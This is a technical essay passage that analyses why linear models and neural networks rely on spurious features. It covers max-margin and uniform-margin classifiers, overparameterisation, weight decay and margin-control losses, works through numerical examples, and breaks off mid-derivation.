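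Puli and colleagues conclude that test accuracy on the minority group is at most 50%, and that on the group's training examples the noise contributes more to the margin than the other two features combined.

The proof divides the classifiers with sufficient margins into those with w_y ≥ B w_z and those with w_y < B w_z, then shows that the smallest norm is in the second set. It uses a lower bound for the first set and an upper bound for the second:

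- if w_y ≥ B w_z, the squared norm is at least 1/(4 + (√d + ε)²/(2Mk)), for any whole number M from 1 to n/(2k);
- the smallest squared norm with w_y < B w_z is at most γ²k(√d + ε)² + (1 + γε√(dk))²/B², where γ = 2/(d − 4ε√(kd)).

Here ε is an allowance for random variation in the noise, and the proof sets ε² proportional to log(3n). If we ignore ε and use the proof's value M = 5, the lower bound is about 10k/d when d is much larger than k. The upper bound, calculated above, is about 4k/d + 1/B². The gap between 4k/d and 10k/d leaves room for the spurious feature's 1/B² term and the random variation.

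Puli and colleagues obtain the upper bound by constructing a classifier with no weight on the stable feature, enough weight on the spurious feature to fit the majority, and noise weights equal to γ times the sum of yδ over the minority. The smallest norm in the set containing this classifier is at most the classifier's own norm.

The lower bound has to hold for every classifier in the first set, so checking one classifier is not enough. Puli and colleagues use convex duality, by which any non-negative weighting of the margin conditions gives a lower bound on the norm. They give equal weight to the k minority examples and to 9k randomly chosen majority examples, so the theorem requires k to be below n/10.

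### Reliance without overparameterisation

Many researchers attribute reliance on spurious features to overparameterisation. Puli and colleagues argue that it can occur without it. Their Corollary 1 covers linear models with fewer weights than examples, so that d = τn for some τ below 1. The conclusion of the theorem then holds, with the same probability, if B is large enough and

k < n × min{1/10, τ/(C₁ log(3n))}.

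How small a minority this requires depends on C₁, whose value follows from the appendix:

C₁ = 2G⁴/(cC²), with G² = 8/3, c = 1/(2e)² and C ≈ 0.0087.

This gives C₁ ≈ 5.6 million. Even with d almost equal to n, the corollary allows no minority examples until the training set has about 109 million examples. With a billion examples, it allows eight and requires B to exceed 7,500. At the main experiment's size (n = 1,000 and d = 300), k would have to be below 0.00001, but the experiment has about 100 minority examples. So the corollary establishes the claim only for spurious features that agree with the label in nearly every example.

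However, the constants are loose, and the claim holds in much more ordinary cases. With n = 10,000, d = 5,000, k = 10 and B = 10, a classifier of the kind used for the upper bound reaches a margin of 1 on every example with a squared norm below 0.06, even allowing generously for random variation. The relation above then limits w_y to 0.06 and the length of w_e to 0.25. The average of the majority's noise vectors has a length of about 0.71, so noise adds at most 0.18 to the majority's average margin. That average must be at least 1, which leaves at least 0.76 for the spurious feature. The max-margin classifier therefore depends far more on the spurious feature than on the stable one, even with half as many weights as examples. The minority is 0.1% of the data in this calculation, compared with 10% in the experiment.

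### The main experiment does not show the max-margin classifier

Puli and colleagues attribute their d = 300 result to the bias towards the max-margin classifier. They infer this from the long training and the tiny final loss, but do not compare the trained model with the max-margin classifier. That comparison is feasible, because standard quadratic optimisation software can compute the classifier for 1,000 examples.

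The bound derived above suggests that the two would differ. The minority has about 100 examples, more than d/4 = 75, so the bound gives

B w_z − w_y ≤ ½√(300/100) − 1 ≈ −0.13.

The stable feature therefore outweighs the spurious one in the max-margin classifier, so accuracy on new minority examples must be above 50%, but the trained model scored about 30%. The number of minority examples varies from sample to sample, but the chance of drawing fewer than 75 is below 1%. The d = 200 run had perfect test accuracy and is on the side of the threshold that the bound predicts.

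The classifier may rely on the spurious feature because training had not yet undone its early steps. Starting from zero weights, the first gradient step changes w_z in proportion to B × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 and w_y in proportion to 1. The spurious feature has size B = 10, so after this step it contributes 80 times as much to the output as the stable feature.

If w_z and w_y are equally large and B is 10, the spurious feature contributes ten times as much as the stable one. The classifier's reliance on the spurious feature also depends on the optimiser, since the calculation is for the L2 max-margin classifier and Adam can tend toward the L∞ one.

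The experiment shows that a model with fewer weights than examples, trained with cross-entropy, can rely on the spurious feature even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly. It does not establish that the L2 max-margin bias causes this reliance. To test that, one would compute the max-margin classifier and track the angle between it and the model's weights during training.

### Slow convergence as a separate cause

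Nagarajan and colleagues had already analysed the effect of unfinished training, which they call statistical skew. In their simplest example, which has no noise, the stable feature equals y, and the spurious feature is yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. The training set contains four distinct points. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for every p below 1, but gradient descent stopped at a finite time still uses it.

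They proved a bound for a wider class of tasks with a perfect stable feature, on datasets where the max-margin classifier does not use the spurious one. Under gradient flow with the loss exp(−margin), the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the stable feature's shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the training time. Up to constant factors, it lies between

log((1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p))))/log t and log(p/(1 − p))/log t.

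Both expressions are zero when p = 0.5 and grow with p, so the effect of a stronger spurious correlation takes longer to fade. In the four-point example, the spurious feature's contribution levels off at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the stable feature's contribution grows like log t. Reducing the ratio to 10% takes a training time (number of steps times learning rate) of about 100,000.

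Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this effect in neural networks by making two copies of a set of images. The spurious feature agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed in the second. They then duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplicates add no margin conditions, so they leave the max-margin problem unchanged, but they change the gradients. Networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed at test time. This happened with a fully connected network on handwritten digits and with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

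In the four-point example, slow convergence alone could not cause low test accuracy once the model fit the training set perfectly, because new minority examples are identical to the training ones. In the linear task, noise makes them differ. The model can use the noise to fit the minority training examples while the spurious feature still outweighs the stable one, and by then the gradients are too small to change that balance quickly.

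### Uneven stable features

Nagarajan and colleagues also identified geometric skew, which can lead the max-margin classifier itself to rely on a spurious feature. It arises when the stable feature is stronger in some examples than in others. They computed max-margin classifiers for handwritten digits, using a fixed random layer of ReLU units as the stable features, and found that the classifier's norm grew with the number of training examples. The few minority examples therefore need a much smaller norm than the whole training set does. They suspect that the norm grows because larger samples contain harder examples.

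Suppose the data has two features. The spurious feature is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the label in the majority and opposing it in the minority. The stable feature always has the sign of the label, and its smallest size in the training data is 1 in the majority and 3 in the minority. Using only the stable feature requires a weight of 1 for all margins to be at least 1, which gives a squared norm of 1. Weights of 0.5 on both features also achieve these margins, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the majority and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in the minority, but their squared norm is only 0.5. The max-margin classifier therefore uses both features. A new minority example whose stable feature has size 1 then gets a margin of 0, and one with a smaller stable feature gets the wrong label. This can happen with any number of training examples, even without noise features.

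The general theorem compares two norms. Let q be the smallest norm that fits the minority using stable features only, divided by the smallest norm that fits all the data that way. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight w_sp in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√q ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/q − 1.

As the minority shrinks, q falls towards zero and the lower bound on w_sp rises towards 1. Reversing the spurious feature lowers a majority example's margin by 2w_sp, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified once w_sp exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees that w_sp exceeds 0.5 only when q is below 1/16.

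Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the spurious feature does not show how much accuracy suffers, and their d = 200 run supports this. They also say that the linear models in the earlier work are overparameterised, but Nagarajan and colleagues say their results do not depend on overparameterisation, which is consistent with the two-feature example. Puli and colleagues add a direct comparison between the spurious and stable weights, and a case in which the stable feature is equally strong in every example, so the reliance on the spurious feature comes from noise alone.

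### How overparameterisation makes memorisation cheap

Sagawa and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, used the same kind of norm argument for a noisy stable feature. Their linear model also has a less noisy spurious feature, and N noise features whose combined squared length stays near a constant σ² as N grows. A classifier that uses the stable feature but not the spurious one has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n examples, because the stable feature is misleading or too weak on them. A classifier that uses the spurious feature but not the stable one memorises only the minority. For large N, they proved that

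- some classifier of the second kind has squared norm at most a constant plus a multiple of k/σ²;
- every classifier of the first kind has squared norm at least a multiple of n/σ².

The max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature when the minority is small enough. One theorem assumes that there are at least 100 minority examples, that they make up no more than one in 2,001 training examples, and that the noise in each feature is within certain limits. The max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds if there are enough noise features. With no noise features, a model trained with extra weight on the minority has a worst-group error below a quarter, for particular noise levels and in the limit of many examples.

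A perfect stable feature removes the second bound. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the stable feature alone fits any number of examples with a squared norm of 1, so a larger majority does not increase the norm required. The max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature there only because memorising the minority takes a squared norm of less than 1. Increasing d lowers that norm in a way that increasing N does not, because each noise feature in the linear task has variance 1 however many there are, so a larger d gives longer noise vectors as well as more weights.

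Sagawa and colleagues found that model size affected worst-group error on the image benchmarks too, when training weighted small groups more heavily so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest ResNet they tried had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the wide ones that fitted the training set perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random features computed from a fixed network. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 random features, and was at least 42.4% for models large enough to reach zero training error. Average error fell with model size on both datasets.

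Without the extra weight on small groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the advantage of small models depends on reweighting. A small model cannot memorise the training set, so heavily weighted minority errors force it to use the stable feature. A model that can fit every training example has the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights, because multiplying an example's loss by a constant does not change which margins are possible.

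Unlike reweighting, removing majority examples changes the max-margin problem. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Puli and colleagues expect the same distinction between reweighting and subsampling when the stable feature is perfect, but note that a model overfits a smaller dataset more easily.

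## What uniform margins guarantee, and what changes with overparameterisation

The max-margin classifier can give the stable feature little weight because it can use noise to fit the minority examples. Puli and colleagues propose requiring instead that every training example have the same margin. They prove that, in the linear task, a classifier that meets this requirement gives the spurious feature no weight if there are fewer features than examples. This result no longer holds when there are more features than examples.

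### The guarantee with fewer features than examples

In Theorem 2, Puli and colleagues consider a linear classifier that has the same margin b > 0 on all n training examples from the linear task, where d < n. With probability 1, its stable weight w_y equals b and all its other weights are zero.

The proof asks what the noise features would have to do. For every margin to equal b, noise must contribute

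- b − w_y − B w_z to each majority example
- b − w_y + B w_z to each minority example.

If w_z is not zero, these two amounts differ, and the noise must contribute exactly the required amount on every example. There are only d − 2 noise weights, so once the two amounts are fixed, d − 2 examples determine all the weights. The noise in any other example is independent of those weights, so its contribution is a Gaussian random number, which has probability zero of equalling the required amount. Both amounts and all the noise weights must therefore be zero, which means w_y = b and w_z = 0.

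Puli and colleagues make this argument for fixed amounts. A classifier can also adjust the two amounts through w_y and w_z, which would let it match one extra example but not two. The theorem still holds because d < n leaves at least three extra examples.

Unlike the theorem about the max-margin classifier, this one places no condition on B and requires only one minority example. Without a minority example, the spurious feature is a larger copy of the stable one, and many classifiers have uniform margins. For B = 10, the smallest-norm classifier among them gets 99% of its margin from the spurious feature.

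The guarantee requires exactly equal margins, but when the minority is small, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature can come close to equal margins on average. Such a classifier can have margin b on the majority and −b on the minority. If k of the n examples are in the minority, its mean squared deviation from b is 4b²k/n, which is 0.4b² when the minority is 10% of the data and 0.004b² when it is 0.1%.

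The theorem also relies on the stable feature having the same size in every example. In the earlier two-feature example, the stable feature was stronger in the minority. If its size is 1 throughout the majority and 3 throughout the minority, and the spurious feature has size 1, then using the stable feature alone gives margins of 1 in the majority and 3 in the minority. The max-margin weights from that example, 0.5 on each feature, make every margin 1. The only linear classifiers with uniform margins are multiples of this one, so a linear classifier with equal margins must use the spurious feature here. A nonlinear model could avoid this by first replacing the stable feature with its sign.

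### Many uniform-margin classifiers

When d is larger than n, requiring every margin to equal b gives n equations in d unknowns. The solutions form a space of d − n dimensions. One of them uses only the stable feature, but the condition does not distinguish it from the others.

Gradient descent selects one particular uniform-margin classifier. Each step adds a combination of training examples to the weights, so training that starts from zero can only reach classifiers whose weights are combinations of training examples. Exactly one of these has margin b on every example, and it is the uniform-margin classifier with the smallest norm. Every loss that depends only on the margin and brings all margins to b therefore leads to the same linear classifier.

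The idealised model from the previous section, with its perpendicular noise vectors and very large B, shows which features this classifier uses. Set the common margin to 1. Contributing an amount a to one example's margin through noise costs a²/d, so the squared norm is

w_y² + [(n − k)(1 − w_y − B w_z)² + k(1 − w_y + B w_z)²]/d.

For a given w_y, the best choice is B w_z = (1 − 2k/n)(1 − w_y). The squared norm then becomes w_y² + q(1 − w_y)², where q = 4k(n − k)/(nd), and it is smallest when

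w_y = q/(1 + q) and B w_z = (1 − 2k/n)/(1 + q).

With 500 examples, 50 of them in the minority, and d = 1,000, q is 0.18. The stable weight is 0.153, and the spurious feature contributes 0.678. Noise accounts for the remaining 0.169 of each majority margin and 1.525 of each minority margin. On new minority examples, the margin has mean −0.53 and standard deviation 0.36, so the classifier gets about 7% of them right. A classifier using only the stable feature would get all of them right, but its squared norm would be 1, compared with 0.153 for this classifier.

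This is also the max-margin classifier of the idealised model, so requiring uniform margins changes nothing there. It is a sum of training examples with positive coefficients, and all its margins equal 1, the property used earlier to identify the max-margin classifier. The previous section's figure of 4% for the same k and d was calculated as if the classifier used no noise on the majority, which is exact only when the majority is very large. With 450 majority examples, using a little noise on them as well reduces the norm.

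### When every example is a support vector

Statisticians call this coincidence support vector proliferation. In high dimensions, every training example can become a support vector, so the max-margin classifier has equal margins on all of them. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) shows that this happens exactly when the max-margin classifier is also the smallest-norm classifier with all margins equal to 1.

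If n training examples have d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and d is of order n log n, every example is a support vector with high probability. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) describe this earlier result by Muthukumar and colleagues in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, extend it to broader conditions and prove a partial converse. They also describe later work that places the transition near d = 2n log n for standard Gaussian features, or about 6,200 features for 500 examples.

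*Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) found the same abundance of support vectors when the average of the features depends on the label, as it does in the linear task. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to kernel methods, which are linear classifiers on a transformed input.

The linear task needs an even higher dimension because its label-bearing features supply part of the margin that noise would otherwise have to supply in full. A majority example in the calculation above needs only 0.17 from noise, while chance overlap with the other noise vectors typically shifts its margin by 0.36. Many majority margins would therefore exceed 1 without any contribution from the example's own noise, and allowing this gives the max-margin classifier a smaller norm. A rough estimate multiplies the threshold by (n − k)/k,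 which gives about 56,000 dimensions for 500 examples with 50 in the minority. At d = 1,000, far below this estimate, the max-margin and uniform-margin classifiers differ.

### How the guarantee fades

Overlap between real noise vectors also increases the weight norm needed for equal margins. For Gaussian noise, producing a given set of noise contributions takes an average squared norm of about 1/(d − n) per unit of squared margin, instead of 1/d. Replacing d with d − n in the formula for q gives the smallest-norm uniform-margin classifier for real noise.

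The table uses 500 examples, 50 of them in the minority. The last column comes from Gordon's comparison theorem, a standard tool for approximating problems with large Gaussian samples. These calculations are not in the paper, and they assume a large B.

| d | Uniform-margin w_y | Uniform-margin B w_z | Minority test accuracy, uniform-margin | Minority test accuracy, max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
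| 300 | 1 | 0 | 100% | about 68% |
| 600 | 0.64 | 0.29 | about 77% | about 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.59 | about 23% | about 9% |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.71 | about 3% | about 1% |

The guarantee therefore weakens gradually once d passes n. Just above n, the classifier has barely enough noise to equalise the margins, and doing so takes a large norm, so it still relies mostly on the stable feature. It begins to rely more on the spurious feature at about d = 725. With twice as many dimensions as examples, uniform margins still more than double the accuracy on new minority examples, but the classifier gets most of them wrong.

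*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) studies a related linear problem in which the stable feature is at least as strong as the spurious one. It uses the smallest-norm classifier that gives each group a chosen margin. If the chosen margins are equal, this is the smallest-norm uniform-margin classifier.

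They proved that each group's error falls exponentially in a quantity that depends on group size. When the two features are equally strong and the margins are equal, this quantity is proportional to the square of the number of examples in the group. With 10 minority and 190 majority examples, it is 361 times smaller for the minority. Uniform margins therefore leave a small minority much worse off even when the spurious feature is no stronger than the stable one. The proof requires the stable signal to grow with the number of examples, n, and the dimension to be at least of order n² log n.

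### Weight decay as a way of choosing

Puli and colleagues acknowledge that an overparameterised model can have more than one uniform-margin classifier, and that something has to determine which one is learned. They rely on weight decay for this, and used it in all their experiments with overparameterised networks. In those experiments, their margin-control losses, which fall as the margin grows to a threshold and rise beyond it, gave better worst-group accuracy than cross-entropy. They infer that choosing among uniform-margin classifiers with a penalty on the norm works better than choosing the max-margin classifier.

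The linear calculation does not support weight decay as the reason. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between each margin and 1, summed over the examples, plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. As λ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the smallest-norm uniform-margin classifier, which already relies on the spurious feature when d is large.

A larger λ makes this worse. The solution is a sum of training examples whose coefficients solve a linear system. The penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of the system's matrix, where the noise vectors already contribute d in the idealised model, so d + λ replaces d in the formulas for w_y and B w_z. With d = 1,000, setting λ = 1,000 lowers the stable weight from 0.153 to 0.083 and raises the spurious contribution from 0.678 to 0.734. The noise weights also shrink, so they less often correct the prediction on a new minority example by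 chance, and accuracy on the minority drops from 7% to about 0.04%.

Even with fewer than n dimensions, the penalty puts the stable feature at a disadvantage, because a feature of size 1 needs a larger weight than one of size 10 for the same effect. With no noise, B = 10 and a minority making up 10% of the data, the spurious feature overtakes the stable one once λ exceeds about 0.46n. A small penalty leaves the guarantee of Theorem 2 nearly intact.

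Results for other linear models are more mixed. Lai and Muthukumar proved that a norm penalty changes their error bounds only by constant factors. In their simulations, which gave the minority larger margins than the majority, a larger penalty lowered the worst-group error somewhat. In their model, the stable feature is no smaller than the spurious one, so limiting the norm does not push the classifier towards the spurious feature.

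Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression with a predictive feature and a spurious one. The penalty strength that minimises the ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. There is therefore no reason to expect a penalty chosen by average validation loss to remove that reliance. They also proved that overparameterisation acts like such a penalty in a random-features model, which trains a linear classifier on fixed random transformations of the input.

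A network's parameter norm has no simple relation to the features it uses, so these results do not show that weight decay harms the networks of Puli and colleagues. But they mean that any advantage of margin-control losses in those networks needs an explanation other than a small norm.

### Equal training margins in long-trained networks

Standard training may itself produce equal margins. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that when training continues long after a network fits its training data, the features entering the last layer become nearly identical within each class, which they called neural collapse. Since the last layer computes the output from those features alone, examples in the same class then have nearly equal margins. Collapse does not determine which parts of the input produced the features, however. A network could recognise majority examples by their background, memorise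 each minority example, and still give both groups the same last-layer features.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for neural collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They compared the spread of features within classes with the distance between class averages, and did not find collapse on any of the four within the usual number of training epochs. Neural collapse therefore shows only that uniform margins would be weak evidence of reliance on the stable feature, not that standard benchmark models already have them.

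Hill and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer on held-out data improves worst-group accuracy mainly because the groups are better balanced in that data, although they had expected collapse to help explain the improvement. The retrained layer also approached its max-margin solution extremely slowly, and its smallest training margin did not correlate well with group accuracy.

### Fitting all the data and ignoring the spurious feature

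A stronger negative result covers every classifier that fits the training data with a margin above some positive level, whether or not the margins are equal. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved it for a linear problem with two training environments, such as data from two hospitals. (Wald is also an author of the paper by Puli and colleagues.) In an environment with parameter θ, an input with label y is

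x = y μ_c + θ y μ_s + noise,

where μ_c is the direction of the stable feature and μ_s that of the spurious one. The first environment has θ = 1, and the second has some other value. The robust error is the classifier's error at the worst θ between −1 and 1.

For suitable signal strengths and a dimension much larger than the number of examples, they show three things, each with probability at least 99%:

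- A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier with robust error as small as desired.
- Some classifier fits all the training data with a substantial margin.
- Any classifier that a learning algorithm produces from the data, and that fits all of it with a margin above the chosen level, has robust error of at least 50%.

The margin in the last statement is relative to the norm of the weights and the typical length of an input. The chosen level can be arbitrarily small if the other parameters are set to match.

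The classifier μ_c ignores the spurious feature and still fits every example, but it is hard to find. The proof draws μ_c and μ_s at random, and in so many dimensions the training examples give little information about directions outside their span. Any part of the weights outside that span therefore has almost no effect on predictions. Within the span, fitting every example requires enough weight on the first environment's examples to make the spurious component at least as large as the stable one.

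The stable feature in the linear task has no noise. In the model of Wald and colleagues, noise slightly blurs the stable signal, so the spurious feature adds information even when the stable one is known. Puli and colleagues give this as the reason why the result of Wald and colleagues does not explain reliance on spurious features in tasks with a perfect stable feature. The linear task also keeps its stable feature in a fixed position, so an algorithm could be hard-coded to use the second coordinate. The fixed position makes no difference to gradient descent from zero, which would learn an equivalent classifier if all the data were rotated.

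The theorem's constants also limit where it applies. If the second environment fully reverses the spurious feature (θ = −1), the theorem applies only when that environment contains less than about 1/4,600 of the data. If the spurious feature is absent there (θ = 0), the theorem applies to environments of any relative size, but it may require the spurious signal to be much stronger than the stable one.

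The two-stage algorithm succeeds because it does not fit all the data. It first trains one classifier per environment on part of that environment's data. It then uses the held-out data to choose a weighted combination of the two classifiers whose average output on examples with label +1 is the same in both environments. The second stage sets only two weights, so it cannot meet this requirement by fitting noise. The algorithm needs to know which environment each example came from.

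Wald and colleagues compared this algorithm with five existing methods for reducing reliance on a spurious feature, using simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. The existing methods beat standard training in low dimensions, but lost that advantage as the dimension grew and they began to fit every example. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained linear classifiers on random features from a fixed network, with a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed positives across backgrounds. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training set perfectly. When used in the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by an average of 20% at every number of features.

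### What else could favour the stable feature

Uniform margins exclude the spurious feature only when the model cannot use noise to equalise them. A network with far more parameters than examples may still be unable to do this, for example if training redraws the noise in every epoch. Image augmentation partly does so by cropping and shifting photographs. In the linear task, redrawing the noise soon produces more distinct examples than features, so Theorem 2 applies again. The classifier can no longer memorise the minority examples, so it has to use the stable feature to raise their margins to the common value.

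Early stopping is another way to avoid fitting noise, but it helps only if the model learns the stable feature first. In the idealised model, trained with a squared loss from a start at zero, the spurious contribution instead rises quickly to 0.8. The stable feature and the noise then grow in a fixed proportion while the spurious contribution slowly falls to 0.678. Stopping early therefore leaves the stable weight below 0.153 and increases reliance on the spurious feature.

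Neural networks may behave differently. In the CelebA experiments of Puli and colleagues, the best model trained with cross-entropy came from epoch 13 of a 20-epoch run with a large learning rate and strong weight decay. Its loss was about 0.4 for both the majority and the minority, on both training and test images. If all margins were equal, that loss would correspond to a margin of only 0.7. Puli and colleagues conclude that these settings controlled the margins, as the losses they propose do. But the model had not yet fitted the training set closely, so less memorisation would explain the result equally well.

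The features a network has learned can matter more than either. Suppose the stable feature in the idealised model has size 3 instead of 1, with 500 examples, 50 in the minority, and d = 1,000 as before. It then contributes 0.62 to each margin and the spurious feature only 0.31, and accuracy on new minority examples rises from 7% to 97%. A network pretrained on many kinds of images might represent birds strongly enough to have this effect. But the smallest-norm uniform-margin classifier is still the max-margin classifier here, so training with cross-entropy would eventually give the same improvement.

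Pretraining could help uniform-margin losses in particular, through the starting weights. In a linear model, the starting weights do not affect the limit of cross-entropy training, but a loss that stops at a fixed margin leads to the uniform-margin classifier closest to them. If uniform-margin training in the original idealised model starts with a stable weight of 0.5 and all other weights at zero, it ends with a stable weight of 0.58 and a spurious contribution of 0.34, and the resulting classifier gets about 91% of new minority examples right. Starting weights that favour the spurious feature would persist in the same way.

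## Loss functions that target uniform margins

Puli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with margin-control losses (MARG-CTRL) to obtain uniform margins. These losses decrease as the margin grows to a threshold and increase beyond it, so an example whose margin is above the threshold contributes a gradient that lowers its own margin.

Suppose a task has a perfect stable feature. A model that uses only this feature can give every example a margin exactly at the threshold, and no model has a lower average loss. Any other model that matches this loss must also have every margin at the threshold. Without weight decay, the models that minimise a margin-control loss are therefore uniform-margin classifiers. In the linear task with fewer features than examples, there is only one such classifier for each threshold, and it gives the spurious feature no weight.

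A loss that stops falling at large margins does not necessarily make margins uniform. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the usual loss for support vector machines, reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there as the margin grows. A classifier with margins of 1 on the minority group and 20 on the majority group has the same hinge loss as one with a margin of 1 everywhere, so hinge loss does nothing to equalize the two groups' margins.

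The spurious feature raises margins on majority examples and lowers them on minority examples, so a model that relies on it tends to have larger margins on the majority. To make the margins uniform, the model has to rely on the spurious feature less, unless it can close the gap by fitting noise.

### One gradient step

A single gradient step on two examples from the linear task, with d = 300 and B = 10, shows the difference from cross-entropy. The majority example has a margin of 5 and the minority example has a margin of 0.5. An example's gradient weight is minus the slope of the loss at its margin. A positive weight raises the example's own margin and a negative one lowers it.

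The comparison uses spectral decoupling (SD), which adds λ times the squared model output to cross-entropy. With labels of +1 and −1, the squared output equals the squared margin, so the gradient weight is

1/(1 + exp(m)) − 2λm.

The table shows one step on the sum of the two losses with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, assuming the two noise vectors are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 298.

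| | Cross-entropy | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight, majority example | 0.007 | −0.993 |
| Gradient weight, minority example | 0.378 | 0.278 |
| Change in the spurious contribution B w_z | −0.037 | −0.127 |
| Change in the stable weight w_y | +0.0004 | −0.0007 |
| Majority margin after the step | 4.97 | 4.58 |
| Minority margin after the step | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Under cross-entropy, the majority example has almost no influence. The minority example gains 0.15, of which 0.11 comes from fitting its own noise. Under SD, the minority example gains 0.21, mostly from a lower weight on the spurious feature, w_z, which both examples now reduce.

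The majority example also lowers the stable weight, w_y, slightly at first. Once the majority margins reach the threshold, the majority examples have zero gradient weight, and minority examples still below the threshold raise w_y while continuing to lower w_z.

The contrast is larger on a full training set. If 900 majority examples have margins of 5 and 100 minority examples have margins of 0.5, the spurious contribution falls 29 times as fast under SD as under cross-entropy.

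### Four margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues propose three new losses and reinterpret SD as a fourth. The losses differ in how strongly they discourage large margins. The table lists gradient weights at three margins, with λ = 0.1 for SD and marg-log, a threshold of 1 for σ-stitch and a temperature of 1 for σ-damp.

| Loss | Minimum at margin | Gradient weight at 0.5 | at 5 | at 10 | Convex in the margin |
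|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.378 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | yes |
| SD | 1.18 | 0.278 | −0.993 | −2.000 | yes |
| Marg-log | 2.65 | 0.298 | −0.032 | −0.020 | no |
| σ-stitch | 1 | 0.378 | −0.953 | −1.000 | yes |
| σ-damp | 1.28 | 0.118 | −0.013 | −0.0002 | no |

Convexity matters most for linear models. A loss that is convex in the margin is also convex in the weights of a linear model, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The other two losses lack this guarantee. None of the four losses is convex in the weights of a deep network.

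#### Spectral decoupling

The SD loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm².

The loss is lowest at the margin m where the two parts of the gradient weight cancel, so that 1/(1 + exp(m)) = 2λm. This equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| λ | Threshold margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.82 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 |

At large margins the penalty dominates and pushes the margin back towards the threshold, with a strength that grows in proportion to the margin. Of the four losses, SD therefore penalizes very confident examples most strongly.

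Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) introduced the penalty in *Gradient Starvation* to stop quickly learned features from holding back the learning of others. They also considered spurious features, and their tests included CelebA. Their formula has λ/2 in place of λ, so λ = 0.1 in their notation gives a threshold of 1.63. Many networks have one output for each class, and the difference between the two outputs serves as f(x). Penalising the square of each output in SD can unintentionally cause the same shift, because the smallest total penalty for a given margin is half as large. In that case, λ = 0.1 in the notation of Puli and colleagues also gives 1.63.

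*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) searched values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.000001, again with the factor of one half. For a single output, these correspond to thresholds from 1.6 to 11.4. An example with a margin of 11.4 has a cross-entropy of about 0.00001, so a network may never reach that margin in a training run of ordinary length. Until it gets close, SD with the smallest λ is almost the same as standard training.

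#### Marg-log

Marg-log replaces the squared penalty with a logarithmic one:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ log(1 + m²).

The loss is smallest at the margin m where 1/(1 + exp(m)) = 2λm/(1 + m²), which is about 2.65 for λ = 0.1. At large margins the loss grows without limit, but only like 2λ log m, and the gradient that pushes the margin back down shrinks like 2λ/m. For λ = 0.1, this push is strongest at a margin of about 4.9, where the gradient weight is −0.032, and the loss is convex between −4.9 and 4.9 and concave outside that range.

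With the same λ, marg-log has a larger target margin than SD and penalizes small deviations from it less. Any margin from about 2.0 to 3.4 gives a marg-log loss within 0.01 of the minimum, whereas for SD the range is only 0.95 to 1.41.

#### σ-stitch

The σ-stitch loss joins cross-entropy to its own mirror image at a chosen threshold u:

- log(1 + exp(−m)) if m ≤ u
- log(1 + exp(−(2u − m))) if m > u.

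The loss is smallest at a margin of u by construction, and margins of u − 1 and u + 1 have the same loss. At large margins, the loss rises almost linearly, and the gradient weight approaches −1 but never passes it. The slope never decreases as the margin grows, so the loss is convex.

The mirror image leaves a kink at the threshold, where the slope jumps from −0.27 to +0.27 for u = 1. With a fixed learning rate, gradient steps can therefore move a margin back and forth across the threshold, so that it never settles there. But in the linear task with fewer features than examples, the kink keeps the optimal margins exactly equal when weight decay is weak enough, because the jump in slope can balance the small pull of weight decay. SD is flat at its minimum, so even slight weight decay moves its optimum away from uniform margins.

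#### σ-damp

The σ-damp loss applies cross-entropy to a damped version of the margin. For a temperature T > 0, the damped margin is

v = m × (1 − σ(m/T)) = m/(1 + exp(m/T)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The loss is log(1 + exp(−v)). For a badly misclassified example the damping factor is close to 1, and the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. For a confident correct example the factor is close to zero.

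Cross-entropy falls as its input rises, so the loss is lowest where v is highest. Write s for m/T, so that v = Ts/(1 + exp(s)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

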